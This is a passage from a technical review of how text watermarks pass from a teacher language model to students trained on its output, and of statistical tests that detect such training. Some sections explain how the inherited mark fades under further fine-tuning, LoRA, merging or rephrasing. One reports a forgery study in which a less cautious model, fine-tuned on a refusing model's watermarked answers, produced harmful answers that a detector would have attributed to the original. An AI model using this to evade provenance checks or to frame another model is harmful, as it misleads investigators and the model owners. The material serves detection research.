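| Green list, k = 0, bonus 1 | 0.0005 | 0.00003 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Green list, k = 1, bonus 1 | 0.00001 | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Gumbel-max, k = 2 | 10⁻⁷⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
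| Gumbel-max, k = 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷³ | 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| Gumbel-max, k = 4 | 4 × 10⁻⁷² | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| KTH, 1 starting point | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| KTH, 256 starting points | 0.0001 | 0.08 | 0.0001 | 0.002 |

Students learned the green-list watermark less well as the number of possible windows grew. At k = 0, where a single list applies everywhere, they reproduced the mark about as strongly as the teacher. At k = 1 their mark was weaker than the teacher's but still easy to detect. At k = 2 it nearly disappeared, although the teacher's own text was as easy to detect as at k = 1, so the mark was harder to learn rather than weaker. Halving the bonus to 1 weakened the mark in both teacher and student.

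Gumbel-max followed the same pattern with longer windows. Its students did much better at k = 2 than the green-list students, probably because the scheme leaves far more evidence per token, as the teacher's p-values show. However, the p-value of 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ is probably too small. At this setting, 34 percent of the three-token sequences in the marked teacher's text were duplicates, and the student trained on that text repeated itself just as much. The detector counted each repeat as new evidence. The student trained on full probabilities repeated only 11 percent of its sequences and still reached a p-value of 2 × 10⁻¹², so most of the effect is probably real.

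With one starting point, KTH uses the same random numbers at the same position in every text, so the student has only 256 sets of biases to learn. With 256 starting points, the student must also work out from the earlier words where in the list of random numbers the text began. Gu and colleagues suggest that this is why sampled text worked better than full probabilities here. Each sampled text follows the list from one starting point, while the ordinary web text used with full probabilities gives no clue about any starting point.

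### Weak marks and more data

A watermark that is barely detectable in one text can be clear across many. For Gumbel-max at k = 4, the sampled-text student's median p-value of 0.3 corresponds to a z-score of about 0.5. If a tester pooled 100 independent texts with that average z-score, the combined z-score would be about 5, or a p-value below one in a million. This matters for commercial watermarks because SynthID-Text, as published, also uses a window of four tokens. The poor results at k = 4 show that a 200-token sample from such a student is too little evidence, but a larger sample might be enough.

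More training also strengthens the mark. Gu and colleagues varied the amount of training from 5 million to 164 million tokens, using green lists at k = 1, Gumbel-max at k = 2 and KTH with four starting points. The p-values fell as the students trained on more tokens, with no sign of levelling off, and even the smallest runs left some trace. Training the full-probability student on the k = 2 green list for five times as long, on more data, lowered its median p-value from 0.1 to 0.012. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) gives the general rule that the more closely a model fits watermarked text, the more of the token-level bias it memorises.

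The learned mark extends to kinds of text that the student did not train on. The sampled-text student at k = 1 had median p-values of 3 × 10⁻⁵ on Wikipedia articles and 5 × 10⁻⁵ on scientific papers. The signal is weaker than on news (8 × 10⁻⁷) but still clear, as one would expect if most of it comes from common words that occur in every subject.

Lowering the student's temperature doesn't remove the watermark either. In this comparison, the student trained on sampled text at k = 1 had a p-value of about 10⁻⁶ at temperature 1 and 5 × 10⁻⁹ when it always chose its most likely token. The bias is part of the student's logits, so dividing them by a temperature of 0.5 doubles the learned bonus along with every other difference between tokens.

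### The cost in text quality

Gu and colleagues measured fluency by *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a reference model would be choosing among at each step. Lower is usually better. With Llama 2 13B as the reference model, unmarked text from the smaller Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 11.8. With the green list at k = 1 and a bonus of 2, perplexity rose to 16.5 for the marked teacher's text, 17.6 for the full-probability student's and 19.2 for the sampled-text student's. Most of the increase comes from the watermark itself, and learning it from samples adds some more.

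For KTH with one starting point, nearly all of the increase in perplexity occurred in the students. The teacher's text had a perplexity of 10.5, against 16.5 and 15.1 for the two Llama students. Under the green list at k = 1, the Pythia student's perplexity was 56.0, compared with 34.7 when the researchers applied the same watermark directly to an untrained copy of Pythia.

Perplexity can also be a misleading measure of text quality, because repetitive text is easy to predict. This is the main reason marked text from the Gumbel-max teacher at k = 2 had a perplexity of only 6.5.

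### Learning without the key or the tokenizer

Training on full probabilities requires the teacher and student to share a vocabulary, since the student has to match the teacher token by token. Training on sampled text removes this requirement, because the text passes between models as ordinary characters, which each model splits into its own tokens. The Pythia student's results were close to the Llama student's, even though the key defines its green lists over Llama's tokens. A preference for "clear" after "were" survives the change of vocabulary, and the detector finds it by splitting the student's text into Llama tokens.

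Students' ability to learn a watermark also makes it easier to forge, because a student can produce the mark without the secret key. Gu and colleagues demonstrated this with Llama 2-Chat, which refuses harmful requests. They collected its watermarked answers to 52,000 ordinary instructions, removed the refusals, and used the rest to fine-tune Alpaca-7B, a less cautious model. On a set of harmful questions, Llama 2-Chat gave no harmful answers, while the fine-tuned Alpaca gave them 71 percent of the time. Those harmful answers had a median p-value of 0.002 on the watermark test, so a detector would often have attributed them to Llama 2-Chat.

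Later studies have extended the result to more models and to the kind of text that distillers now collect. *Watermark Basins* (2026) analyses text through the gradients it produces in a probe model. It covers 24 student architectures, four teachers and four watermarking schemes, and finds that three-token windows are the hardest to detect. *TextSeal* also uses three-token windows, and tests students trained on marked reasoning traces. It scores each window only at its first occurrence in a trace, because a student can copy a favoured token from earlier in the same text without having learned any bias.

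### What further training does to the mark

Fine-tuning on unmarked text reverses this learning, because the loss pulls the student towards unmarked frequencies in every context that occurs in the new text. Gu and colleagues took three students that had learned their marks from full probabilities and trained them on ordinary web text for another 2,500 steps, about 41 million tokens. After this, tests on 200-token texts no longer detected the marks.

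*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović et al., 2025) measured how further fine-tuning weakens a green-list watermark (k = 1) in a Llama 2 7B student. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, the detector initially caught 99 percent of the student's 200-token texts. It caught 35 percent after 500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text, and 22 percent after 2,500 steps. After 2,500 steps of LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters, it caught 52 percent.

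How much of the watermark survived depended heavily on the subject of the new text. After 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning on mathematics problems, the student still produced news texts in which the detector found the watermark 55 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent with LoRA. The watermark faded faster in its mathematical writing. This fits the window account, because fine-tuning corrects the bias only after windows that appear in the new text.

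Marks also last longer if the student learned them from more text. In a small GPT-2 model, Gloaguen and colleagues compared a mark learned from about 40 million tokens with one learned from about 9 billion. After 2,500 steps of further training on web text, detection was 73 percent for the mark learned from less text and 84 percent for the one learned from more. After as many steps on mathematics, the figures were 66 and 91 percent.

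Storing the Llama student's weights at lower precision, down to four bits each, left watermark detection at 98 percent or more, but merging them in equal parts with the unmarked original's weights cut it to 50 percent. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) proposes a training method to help learned watermarks survive such merges.

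## Testing whether a model was trained on watermarked text

Gu and colleagues trained their students only on watermarked text, and 200 tokens of a student's output were often enough to detect the watermark. Suspect models are harder to test in practice. A developer may mix a little of the teacher's text into a much larger collection, and the teacher's owner may not know which texts were used. The owner may also have only an ordinary customer's access to the suspect model. In 2024, Sander and colleagues designed tests for these conditions and measured the smallest share of watermarked text they could detect.

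### Two definitions and four settings

Sander and colleagues define radioactivity by what a test can establish, and they give one definition for datasets and one for models:

- A dataset is *α-radioactive* if a test on the suspect can reject, with a p-value below α, a null hypothesis that holds for every model that did not train on that dataset.
- A teacher is α-radioactive if a test can do the same with a null hypothesis that holds for every model that did not train on the teacher's outputs.

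A small α means strong radioactivity, and a value near 0.5 means that the test found nothing.

For a green-list watermark, the null hypothesis is that the number of green tokens follows a binomial distribution. The test is valid only if this holds for every model not trained on watermarked text, and much of the work goes into ensuring that it does.

If an owner marks all of a teacher's output with one key, a student trained on any part of it would carry the same trace. A positive result is then evidence that the student was trained on some of that output, but it doesn't identify which part. To test for one dataset, the owner needs a key that marks nothing else. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* uses a separate key for each set of test questions.

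There are four test settings, which combine two levels of access to the suspect model with two levels of knowledge about its training data. With *open-model* access, the owner can run any text through the suspect and read its logits, perhaps because the developer has published the model. With *closed-model* access, the owner sees only generated text. In a *supervised* test, the owner has the texts on which the suspect may have trained, for instance because the developer used an identifiable account and the owner saved the answers. In an *unsupervised* test, the owner has no such record. Sander and colleagues consider this the most realistic case, since a developer can avoid identification by using other people's accounts.

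Supervision can also be partial. The *degree of supervision* is the share of the owner's records that the developer used. If a developer collects 200,000 answers from the teacher, keeps 20,000 and adds 380,000 texts from elsewhere, the degree of supervision is 10 percent, and marked text makes up 5 percent of the training data.

### Why ordinary detection is weak

Running the usual watermark detector on a suspect model's output gives only a weak signal, even if the model was trained on watermarked text, because much of the output follows windows of tokens that were absent from that training text.

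Suppose the green list covers a quarter of the vocabulary, and after this dilution 26% of the suspect model's tokens are green instead of 25%. Whether the difference is detectable depends on the number of tokens.

| Tokens scored | Green tokens expected | Green tokens found | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 | 260 | 0.7 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 2,600 | 2.3 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 25,000 | 26,000 | 7.3 | about 10⁻¹³ |

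A detector for marked documents normally reads a few hundred tokens. Sander and colleagues scored hundreds of thousands.

Choosing the right tokens to score helps even more. Suppose the green share of 0.26 is an average, and a tenth of the tokens follow windows that the student learned. Those tokens are green 35 percent of the time, and the rest 25 percent. Scoring all 100,000 tokens gives a z-score of 7.3, but scoring only the 10,000 that follow learned windows gives 23. The owner can't identify these tokens exactly, but can approximate them in two ways, depending on access.

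### Reading mode

With open-model access, the owner can run the suspect model on the same contexts in which the teacher generated its watermarked text. Sander and colleagues call this *reading mode*.

1. The owner feeds a watermarked text from the teacher through the suspect.
2. At each position, the owner records the token that the suspect considers most likely to come next.
3. The owner rebuilds the green list from the tokens that precede that position in the text, and counts the prediction if it is green.

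The suspect model generates no text, and the teacher's own tokens don't count towards the score. Many of those tokens are green because the watermark favoured them, so counting them would make every model appear to have been trained on watermarked text.

Recording only the most likely token can turn a small bias into a clear signal. In the toy model, "good" leads "clear" by 0.51 in logits. Suppose a student has learned a bonus of 0.6 for the green tokens "clear" and "striking". If it generated text at this point, it would write a green token 50 percent of the time, up from 35 percent. But its most likely token changes from "good", which is red, to "clear", which is green. Where a red token leads every green token by more than 0.6, the same bonus doesn't change the most likely token, so the evidence comes from positions where the lead is smaller.

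In a supervised test, the owner uses the texts from the records. In an unsupervised test, the teacher model generates new watermarked text of the kind the developer probably used, such as English dialogues. The suspect model was not trained on these new texts, but they share many common windows with its training data.

### Scoring only likely windows

With closed-model access, the owner has to prompt the suspect model and analyze its answers. Sander and colleagues add a filter, a list of token windows that probably appeared in watermarked text used to train the suspect model. The detector skips any token whose window is not on the list.

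In a supervised test, the list contains the windows in the recorded texts. The owner can also prompt the suspect model with the recorded questions, since its answers are then likely to resemble the marked answers it trained on. In an unsupervised test, the list comes from new watermarked text that the teacher generates.

In a supervised test of a student trained on 1 percent marked data, the filter lowered the p-value from about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹² after 75,000 tokens. Sander and colleagues also compared results with and without the filter using ordinary, unmarked prompts and 10 percent marked data. The average gain was small, from 10⁻⁴·⁷ without a filter to 10⁻⁵·² with the unsupervised list and 10⁻⁵·⁵ with the supervised one. The gain was larger in the worst of the ten runs, where the p-value fell from 0.013 to 0.004 with the unsupervised list and 0.0002 with the supervised one.

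### De-duplication and false alarms

Feeding marked text to a suspect model risks a false positive, because language models tend to repeat text from their input. Sander and colleagues give the example of a marked text that contains "The weather is nice" twice, where "nice" happens to be green after "weather is". At the second occurrence, an innocent model may predict "nice" only because the sentence appeared earlier. Similarly, if a marked instruction asks the suspect to repeat a sentence, an innocent model will return the teacher's green tokens.

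The tests therefore follow two rules. The detector counts each combination of window and token only once, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommended for ordinary detection. It also skips any window that already appears in the suspect model's context, which is the earlier part of the passage in reading mode and the prompt in a closed-model test. Sander and colleagues prove that, under both rules and with an ideal hash function, the green count follows a binomial distribution if the model never trained on the marked text.

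As a check, the test was run on a student trained only on unmarked text. The p-values for such a model should average 0.5. The table shows the averages after about a million tokens.

| Access | First rule only | Both rules |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.053 | 0.46 |
| Closed | below 10⁻³⁰ | 0.42 |

With the first rule alone, the closed-model test would have wrongly concluded, with apparent certainty, that a model was trained on watermarked text. With both rules, the averages are slightly below 0.5. Sander and colleagues suggest that this is because sequences shorter than the window still create some dependence between tokens.

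To save computation, the researchers ran this check on only one innocent student, varying the keys, watermarks and texts. Fernandez, who co-led the study, concedes in his thesis that the check gives some evidence for the test's validity but does not establish it.

Even a small error in the null hypothesis can cause a false positive when the sample is large. Sander and colleagues show this with an older type of watermark, which replaces words with chosen synonyms. Its test assumes that natural text uses each synonym at a fixed rate. Because this assumption is slightly wrong, the test gave unmarked text a p-value of 0.76 for 10 lines but 9 × 10⁻¹³ for 1,000 lines.

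The choice of key can cause a similar problem. Averaged over keys, the hash function treats all tokens alike, but a particular key may happen to favour common phrases. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) gives the example of a green share that rises from 0.5 to 0.505 in unmarked text. This shift is too small to detect in a 200-token document but would produce a z-score of about 7.7 in a test of 600,000 tokens. The study tried 50 keys for each configuration on 100 short unmarked texts and kept the best-behaved one. Those texts contain only about 20,000 tokens in total, too few to rule out a shift of this size. A safer check is to run the full-length test, with the actual key, on models known not to have been trained on the watermarked text.

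Some watermarks are unsuitable for reading mode with any key. WaterMax, for example, generates several ordinary drafts and keeps the one with the most green tokens. This favours drafts in which the natural next words happen to be green, so a model with similar language habits predicts those words even if it never trained on watermarked text. In a test on about 100,000 tokens of WaterMax text, *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* reports a false alarm with a p-value of 10⁻⁶. Two versions of the green-list scheme gave p-values of 0.93 and 0.76.

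### The experiment

In the main experiment, the teacher was Llama-2-chat-7B. The student was Llama-1-7B, an older Meta model trained on different data, which avoided any resemblance from a shared starting point.

The teacher wrote about 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, or 14 million tokens, using a method called Self-Instruct. In each prompt, the researchers showed it a few examples and asked for 20 more. They produced one such dataset without a watermark and another with a green-list watermark. The watermark used a two-token window, a bonus of 3 and a green list covering a quarter of the vocabulary, which made it detectable in about 100 tokens with a p-value of 10⁻⁶.

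They then mixed the two datasets so that 0, 1, 5, 10, 50 or 100 percent of the pairs were marked, and fine-tuned a student on each mixture for three passes through the data. Because the unmarked pairs also came from the teacher, the mixtures differed only in how much of the text carried the watermark.

The watermark had little effect on the students' performance. Across four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, the student trained on no marked data averaged 15.8 percent, and the one trained entirely on marked data averaged 15.7 percent. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, they scored 33.6 and 31.0 percent, but the student with 5 percent marked data scored 34.7 percent. A developer would therefore be unlikely to notice the watermark from a student's scores.

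The 2024 study used small models. *TextSeal* and *Watermark Basins* have since retested the approach on students trained on reasoning traces.

### How much marked text is enough

The open-model tests scored 225,000 predictions. The closed-model tests usually drew about 1.5 million tokens from the student, and about 600,000 remained after filtering and de-duplication. The table shows p-values for small shares of marked data. A dash means Sander and colleagues did not report a p-value below 10⁻⁵.

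| Setting | 1% marked | 5% marked | 10% marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, supervised | below 10⁻³⁰ | below 10⁻³⁰ | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Closed, supervised | below 10⁻¹⁰ | below 10⁻¹⁰ | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Open, unsupervised | – | below 10⁻⁵ | about 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Closed, unsupervised | – | – | about 10⁻⁵ |

Knowing the training texts made the largest difference. An owner who knew them could detect the training when only 1 percent of the data was watermarked, even if they could see only the student's answers. Otherwise, the owner needed about 5 percent with open access and 10 percent with closed access.

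Open access also gives more evidence per token. In unsupervised tests of the student whose training data was 10 percent marked, 250,000 tokens gave an average p-value of about 10⁻¹² in reading mode, compared with 10⁻³ in the closed-model test.

The closed, unsupervised result is less secure than it looks in the table. Its figures are averages of the logarithm of the p-value, usually over ten runs on different texts, and Sander and colleagues acknowledge that such an average is not strictly a p-value. In the filter comparison described above, which also used 10 percent marked data, the unsupervised closed-model test averaged 10⁻⁵·², but one of its ten runs gave a p-value as high as 0.004. The researchers also did not repeat the training with different data for each setting, so the runs don't show how much the result depends on the particular student.

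Closed-model tests are also limited by the number of queries they require. The main runs used about 10,000 queries to the student, although Fernandez estimates that about 1,000 are enough for a confident result. A company that sells access to its model could notice or block queries at either volume.

Partial records are still valuable. In the open-model test with 5 percent marked data, the p-value depended on the degree of supervision as follows.

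| Share of the owner's records that the developer used | Average p-value |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10⁻⁵·⁸ |
| 1% | 10⁻⁶·⁵ |
| 5% | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 10% | below 10⁻³⁰ |

When the student trained on only 0.1 percent of the owner's records, the test is close to an unsupervised one. An owner who can narrow the search to accounts where 10 percent of the output is relevant does about as well as one who knows exactly which texts the student trained on.

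### The size of the window

Sander and colleagues used a simpler experiment for the remaining questions about the watermark itself. They had Llama-2-7B continue the openings of English Wikipedia articles, watermarked all the generated text, and trained Llama-1-7B on the results. They adjusted the watermarks so that the training texts were about equally easy to detect, then scored 30,000 tokens from each student in a closed-model test.

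| Window size k | Green list | Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁴⁴ | 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

The drop agrees with Gu and colleagues' results. At k = 4, they found almost no trace of the watermark in the Gumbel-max student using 200-token tests. Here, testing 30,000 tokens gave an average p-value of 0.002, even though the student trained on about a tenth as much text. This suggests that a faint trace exists and that larger samples help detect it, but individual runs varied widely. Neither study tested SynthID-Text, which also uses four-token windows.

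Sander and colleagues found that testing more tokens eventually stopped lowering the p-values. Common windows appear early in a sample, and the detector can count each combination of window and token only once, so the tokens it counts later increasingly come from rare windows that the student never learned.

The watermark can also carry a message. The researchers tried a variant that encodes a string of 8, 16 or 32 bits, and recovered bits from the student's answers in supervised closed-model tests. The accuracy of the recovered bits rose with the share of watermarked data and fell with the message's length. The teacher model's owner could in principle use such a message to identify the account that collected the text.

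### How the student trains

The next table shows results for students trained entirely on watermarked instructions. Sander and colleagues tested them in the open, unsupervised setting with only 10,000 predictions. For the standard student, they trained all parameters for three passes over the data. The learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was 10⁻⁵.

| Change from the standard student | Average p-value |
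|---|---|
| None | 10⁻³² |
| Learning rate five times higher | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| Learning rate ten times higher | 10⁻⁵⁸ |
| One pass through the data | 10⁻²¹ |
| Four passes | 10⁻³⁵ |
| Q-LoRA, a form of LoRA, instead of full fine-tuning | 10⁻¹¹ |
| Student with 13 billion parameters | 10⁻³³ |
| Teacher with 13 billion parameters | 10⁻³¹ |
| Teacher with 65 billion parameters | 10⁻³² |

The trace grew stronger the more closely the student fitted its training text. Q-LoRA weakened it most, which matters because small developers often use such methods to save memory. Model size made almost no difference, but the largest student tested had only 13 billion parameters.

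Detection also depended on the rest of the training data. With 10 percent marked data, the p-value fell from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻³² when the other 90 percent of the instructions came from people instead of the unmarked teacher. Sander and colleagues speculate that the human text shared fewer word sequences with the marked text. Unmarked text from the same teacher repeats many of those sequences and pulls the student back towards the unmarked frequencies. If this explanation is right, detection was harder in the main experiment than it would be if a developer added some of the teacher's output to mostly human data.

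All these students were fine-tuned from existing models. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* extends reading mode to models trained from scratch. The researchers used a watermarked Llama model to rephrase the questions of three standard benchmarks, about 500,000 tokens in all. They mixed these questions into the training data of one-billion-parameter models, each trained on 10 billion tokens. Once the leaked questions had raised a model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, by 5 percent, the test gave a p-value below 10⁻³. Models trained without the questions gave values near 0.5. This was a supervised, open-model test, the easiest of the four settings.

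### Guessing the wrong kind of text

An unsupervised test works best if the owner correctly guesses what kind of text the developer collected. To test the effect of a wrong guess, Sander and colleagues prompted a student trained on watermarked English text with the openings of Wikipedia articles in several languages. They scored 250,000 tokens per language in closed-model tests.

| Language | p-value |
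|---|---|
| English | below 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| French | 10⁻⁷·⁸ |
| Spanish | 10⁻⁵·⁷ |
| German | 10⁻⁴ |
| Catalan | 10⁻²·¹ |

The mark was far weaker in the other four languages than in English, but it did not disappear. Some learned windows also appeared in those languages, perhaps because names, numbers and punctuation occur in all five.

An owner who doesn't know where to look can test several kinds of text and combine the results by *Fisher's method*. It adds up the logarithms of the p-values and multiplies the sum by −2:

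X = −2 Σ ln p_i

If the suspect model was not trained on watermarked text and the tests are independent, X follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per test, which gives a single combined p-value. For the four languages other than English, X is about 90 and the combined p-value is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, smaller than any of the four individual p-values. With English included, the combined p-value is below 10⁻⁵⁰.

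Combining the tests with Fisher's method also avoids the common error of reporting only the best result, because the method includes the unsuccessful tests. An owner who ran 100 tests on a model that was not trained on the watermarked text should expect the lowest p-value to be about 0.01 by chance.

### Trying to remove the trace

A developer who suspects a watermark might train the student again on clean text. Sander and colleagues took the student trained on 10 percent watermarked data and fine-tuned it again on OASST1, a collection of human-written conversations. In the open, unsupervised test, the evidence of watermarked training weakened, with the average p-value rising from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸.

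The evidence weakened only fairly modestly, although the change in the p-value looks enormous. The corresponding z-score fell by 30 percent, from about 7.9 to 5.6. Since the z-score grows with the square root of the number of tokens, an owner could make up for this loss with about twice as many tokens, if the extra tokens were as informative as the first.

The result also fits with Gu and colleagues' finding that further training hid the marks in their students. They tested texts of 200 tokens, whereas the reading-mode test here scored 225,000 predictions, so a trace too weak to detect in their test can still be obvious in this one.

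Sander and colleagues ran this experiment once, on one dataset, and did not search for the best way to erase the mark. They mention two other defences they did not test. A developer could rephrase the marked text before training, or use *differentially private* training, which limits how much a model can learn from any single example. Fernandez accepts that a skilled attacker might remove the trace entirely.

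### Comparison with unmarked text

A teacher's owner who never used a watermark can still try *membership inference*, which looks for signs that a model was trained on particular texts. A model usually has a lower loss on its training texts, meaning that it predicts them better than other texts. Sander and colleagues built such a test for comparison.

They cut the teacher's recorded answers into passages of 256 tokens and measured the student's loss on each. They adjusted each loss for how far a standard compression program could shrink the passage, since simple text is easy to predict even for a model that has never seen it. They did the same for new answers from the teacher that the student could not have seen, and compared the two sets of losses with a *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*. For each loss value, this test compares the share of passages in each set that fall below it, then takes the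 largest difference. If the student had trained on none of the recorded answers, the two sets of losses should look alike.

When the tester knew exactly which texts the developer had trained on, membership inference worked as well as the watermark test, with a p-value of about 10⁻³⁰. It became less effective as the tester's records included more texts that the developer had not used. Its p-value was below 10⁻⁵ when the developer had used more than 2 percent of the recorded texts, but it was ineffective below that share. The watermark test still reached 10⁻⁵·⁸ when the developer had used only 0.1 percent.

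Membership inference can't work in an unsupervised test because there are no records to compare. It also needs the student's probabilities, so it can't be used with closed-model access. An owner could instead try to get the student to output its training texts, but models reproduce only a tiny fraction of them word for word, and this would not yield a reliable p-value.

Even in the supervised open setting, the comparison works only if the new answers are the same kind as the recorded ones. If the owner has since updated the teacher, or can't reproduce the developer's prompts, the two sets may differ for reasons unrelated to training. The watermark test avoids this problem because it doesn't need a second set of text.

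## Detecting distilled reasoning models from their answers alone

The students in the 2024 experiments learned from short instructions and answers. Distillers now also collect *reasoning traces*, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer. Many providers hide these traces, but *Watermark Basins* cites work that extracted them from commercial models at scale. The watermark on such text is now usually distortion-free, and outsiders may see only a suspect model's answers. Two 2026 papers from Meta, by teams that include Sander and Fernandez, measure how well a watermark's statistical trace can be detected under these conditions.

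### TextSeal's two keys

*TextSeal*, released in May 2026, presents a distortion-free watermark built on Gumbel-max. With plain Gumbel-max, a repeated prompt always gets the same answer, so TextSeal uses two secret keys. For each token, it picks the first key with probability 0.9 or the second with probability 0.1, then applies the Gumbel-max rule with that key.

Because the key that produced each token is unknown, the detector computes the Gumbel-max score under both keys and adds 90 percent of the first score to 10 percent of the second. In unmarked text, this sum has a mean of 1 per token and a variance of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The resulting z-score is about 91 percent (√0.82) of what a single key would give, so the detector needs about 22 percent more text for the same confidence. With an even split, it would need twice as much text as with a single key. An uneven split should also make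 the mark easier to find in students. Gu and colleagues found only weak traces of two keys that each marked half of a student's training text, whereas here the first key is used for nine tokens in ten.

TextSeal's detector also gives more weight to positions where the teacher had several plausible next tokens. A small auxiliary model estimates the entropy at each position from the text. On answers from Qwen 3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, this weighting lowered the median p-value from about 10⁻⁴·⁸ to 10⁻⁶·².

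The third addition is *localized detection*, which finds marked passages inside longer documents. If a human-written report contains one watermarked paragraph, the unmarked text dilutes the signal in a whole-text score. TextSeal's detector therefore scores overlapping stretches of 50 tokens, 100 tokens, 200 tokens and so on. It keeps the most significant ones and raises their p-values to account for the number of stretches searched. When 400 marked tokens were inserted into Wikipedia text, the whole-text score stopped being significant once the document reached about 4,000 tokens, but the search still gave a p-value below 10⁻⁴ at 12,000. In an 8,000-token document, the search also found the mark when the 400 tokens were split into three pieces, but not five.

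Localized detection could help an investigator who obtains a suspect's training data. It is less useful on a suspect model's own output, where the learned bias is spread thinly across the whole text. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* (December 2026) already describes a stronger detector for marked documents.

### Transfer to students

The TextSeal researchers tested whether students inherit the mark. Their teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model that is itself a student of R1, and their student was the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. The teacher wrote solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems that the student could not yet solve. The researchers discarded traces that were unfinished, repetitive or wrong, and fine-tuned the student on the rest with LoRA. All the watermarks used three-token windows.

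They then ran the open, supervised test from 2024 in reading mode on the training traces, scoring 1.4 to 2.2 million predictions per student. Before training, the student scored 64.5 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Watermark | Traces kept | Student's GSM8K score | Student's p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextSeal, with entropy weights | 2,352 | 79.9% | 2 × 10⁻³⁶ |
| Gumbel-max | 1,991 | 78.8% | 2 × 10⁻²⁵ |
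| SynthID-Text | 2,408 | 75.2% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| None | 2,400 | 75.5% | – |

All three marks clearly passed to the student. The exact exponents are less informative, since a separate comparison of weighting formulas in the same paper gives 10⁻¹¹⁰ for TextSeal. TextSeal's lead over Gumbel-max depends on the amount of training text. Text generated with Gumbel-max often fell into repetitive loops, so fewer and shorter reasoning traces passed the filter. When the researchers equalised the amount of training text, Gumbel-max left the stronger mark.

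The SynthID-Text result fills a gap in earlier studies of student models, but it used ten tournament rounds and a three-token window rather than the 30 rounds and four-token window that the published system generally uses. The test also required access to the student's weights and the exact texts it had trained on.

### A watermark direction in the weights

*Watermark Basins*, published in October 2026, describes a test that needs neither. The idea came from a measurement inside a student. The researchers fine-tuned the same base model twice, with the same prompts and settings, once on watermarked traces and once on unmarked traces from the same teacher. If each weight is treated as a coordinate, training moves the model from one point to another in a space with billions of dimensions. The move made by the student with unmarked traces defines the *task direction*. The researchers took the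 other student's move and subtracted the part that lay along the task direction:

Δ_wm = Δ_total − (Δ_total · Δ_task / |Δ_task|²) Δ_task

Here Δ_total is the change in the student's weights after training on watermarked traces, and Δ_task is the change after training on unmarked ones. Suppose unmarked training moves the weights 10 units east, and watermarked training moves them 9 units east and 1 unit north. Removing the eastward part leaves 1 unit north, which is the *watermark direction*.

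The researchers then shifted the watermarked student's weights along each direction and repeated the open-model test at every point. A short shift along the watermark direction erased the trace, but the trace survived much longer shifts along the task direction. They call the long, narrow region where the trace survives a *watermark basin*. Its shape suggested that further training might change what a student can do without removing the trace.

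This map comes from one student with one key. The remainder also contains more than the watermark. The two students were trained on different sampled solutions to the same problems, so they would have differed somewhat even if neither set of traces had been watermarked.

### From answers to a ranking of keys

The new test measures how the suspect's text would change the weights of another model, called the *probe*, because a tester who sees only text cannot measure changes in the suspect's own weights.

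1. **Turning text into gradients.** The probe is a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B by default, with a LoRA adapter. The tester trains the adapter briefly on about 450 unmarked traces from the teacher and then freezes it. For any text, the *gradient* is the direction in which a small change to the adapter's parameters would raise the text's probability fastest. The tester averages the gradients of about 1,900 answers from the suspect. The tester does the same for 512 answers that the teacher writes under the true key, and for 512 under each of 999 *decoy keys*, random keys that never marked any text the suspect could have collected. A fixed random projection shrinks each average to 8,192 numbers while roughly preserving the angles between them.
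2. **Removing what clean models share.** The tester has 43 public models answer questions of the same kind at three temperatures. A standard method, principal component analysis, finds the 100 directions in which their gradients vary most, and the tester removes these directions from every gradient.
3. **Ranking the keys.** The tester computes the cosine similarity between what is left of the suspect's gradient and what is left of each key's, then notes where the true key ranks among the 1,000.

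The toy model shows why the gradients contain the mark. Suppose the probe gives "clear" a probability of 0.30 after "The results were". As in training, the average push on the logit for "clear" is the rate at which the suspect writes the word minus the probe's probability. The push is zero if the suspect writes "clear" 30 percent of the time, and +0.38 if it has learned from the watermark to write "clear" 68 percent of the time. The teacher's text under the true key pushes the same way, while text under a decoy key that favours other words does not. Each bias is small, but the gradient sums them over all positions.

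The second stage matters because solutions to mathematics problems resemble one another regardless of the key, which hides the small differences between keys. With a one-token window and a 5 percent false positive rate, removing the shared directions raised the detection rate for students from 70 to 92 percent.

The test doesn't use the watermark's scoring formula, so the same steps work for any keyed watermark. Preparing the 1,000 keys takes about 450 hours on a single graphics processor (GPU), but the owner can reuse the results for every suspect. Testing each suspect then takes about 1.6 GPU-hours, not including the work of collecting its answers.

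### Why the rank is a p-value

The p-value comes from the true key's place in the ranking:

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the true key) / 1,000

If three decoys beat the true key, p is 0.004. This p-value is valid because the owner draws all 1,000 keys in the same way and uses the same teacher, prompts, probe and removed directions for each. If the suspect has not trained on text marked with the true key, that key is equally likely to take any rank, so its chance of coming first is 1 in 1,000. Unusual habits in the suspect's writing don't change these odds, since they are as likely to resemble a decoy's text as the true key's. The tester therefore doesn't need a formula for the scores of innocent models, and can keep the repeated windows that the 2024 test has to discard.

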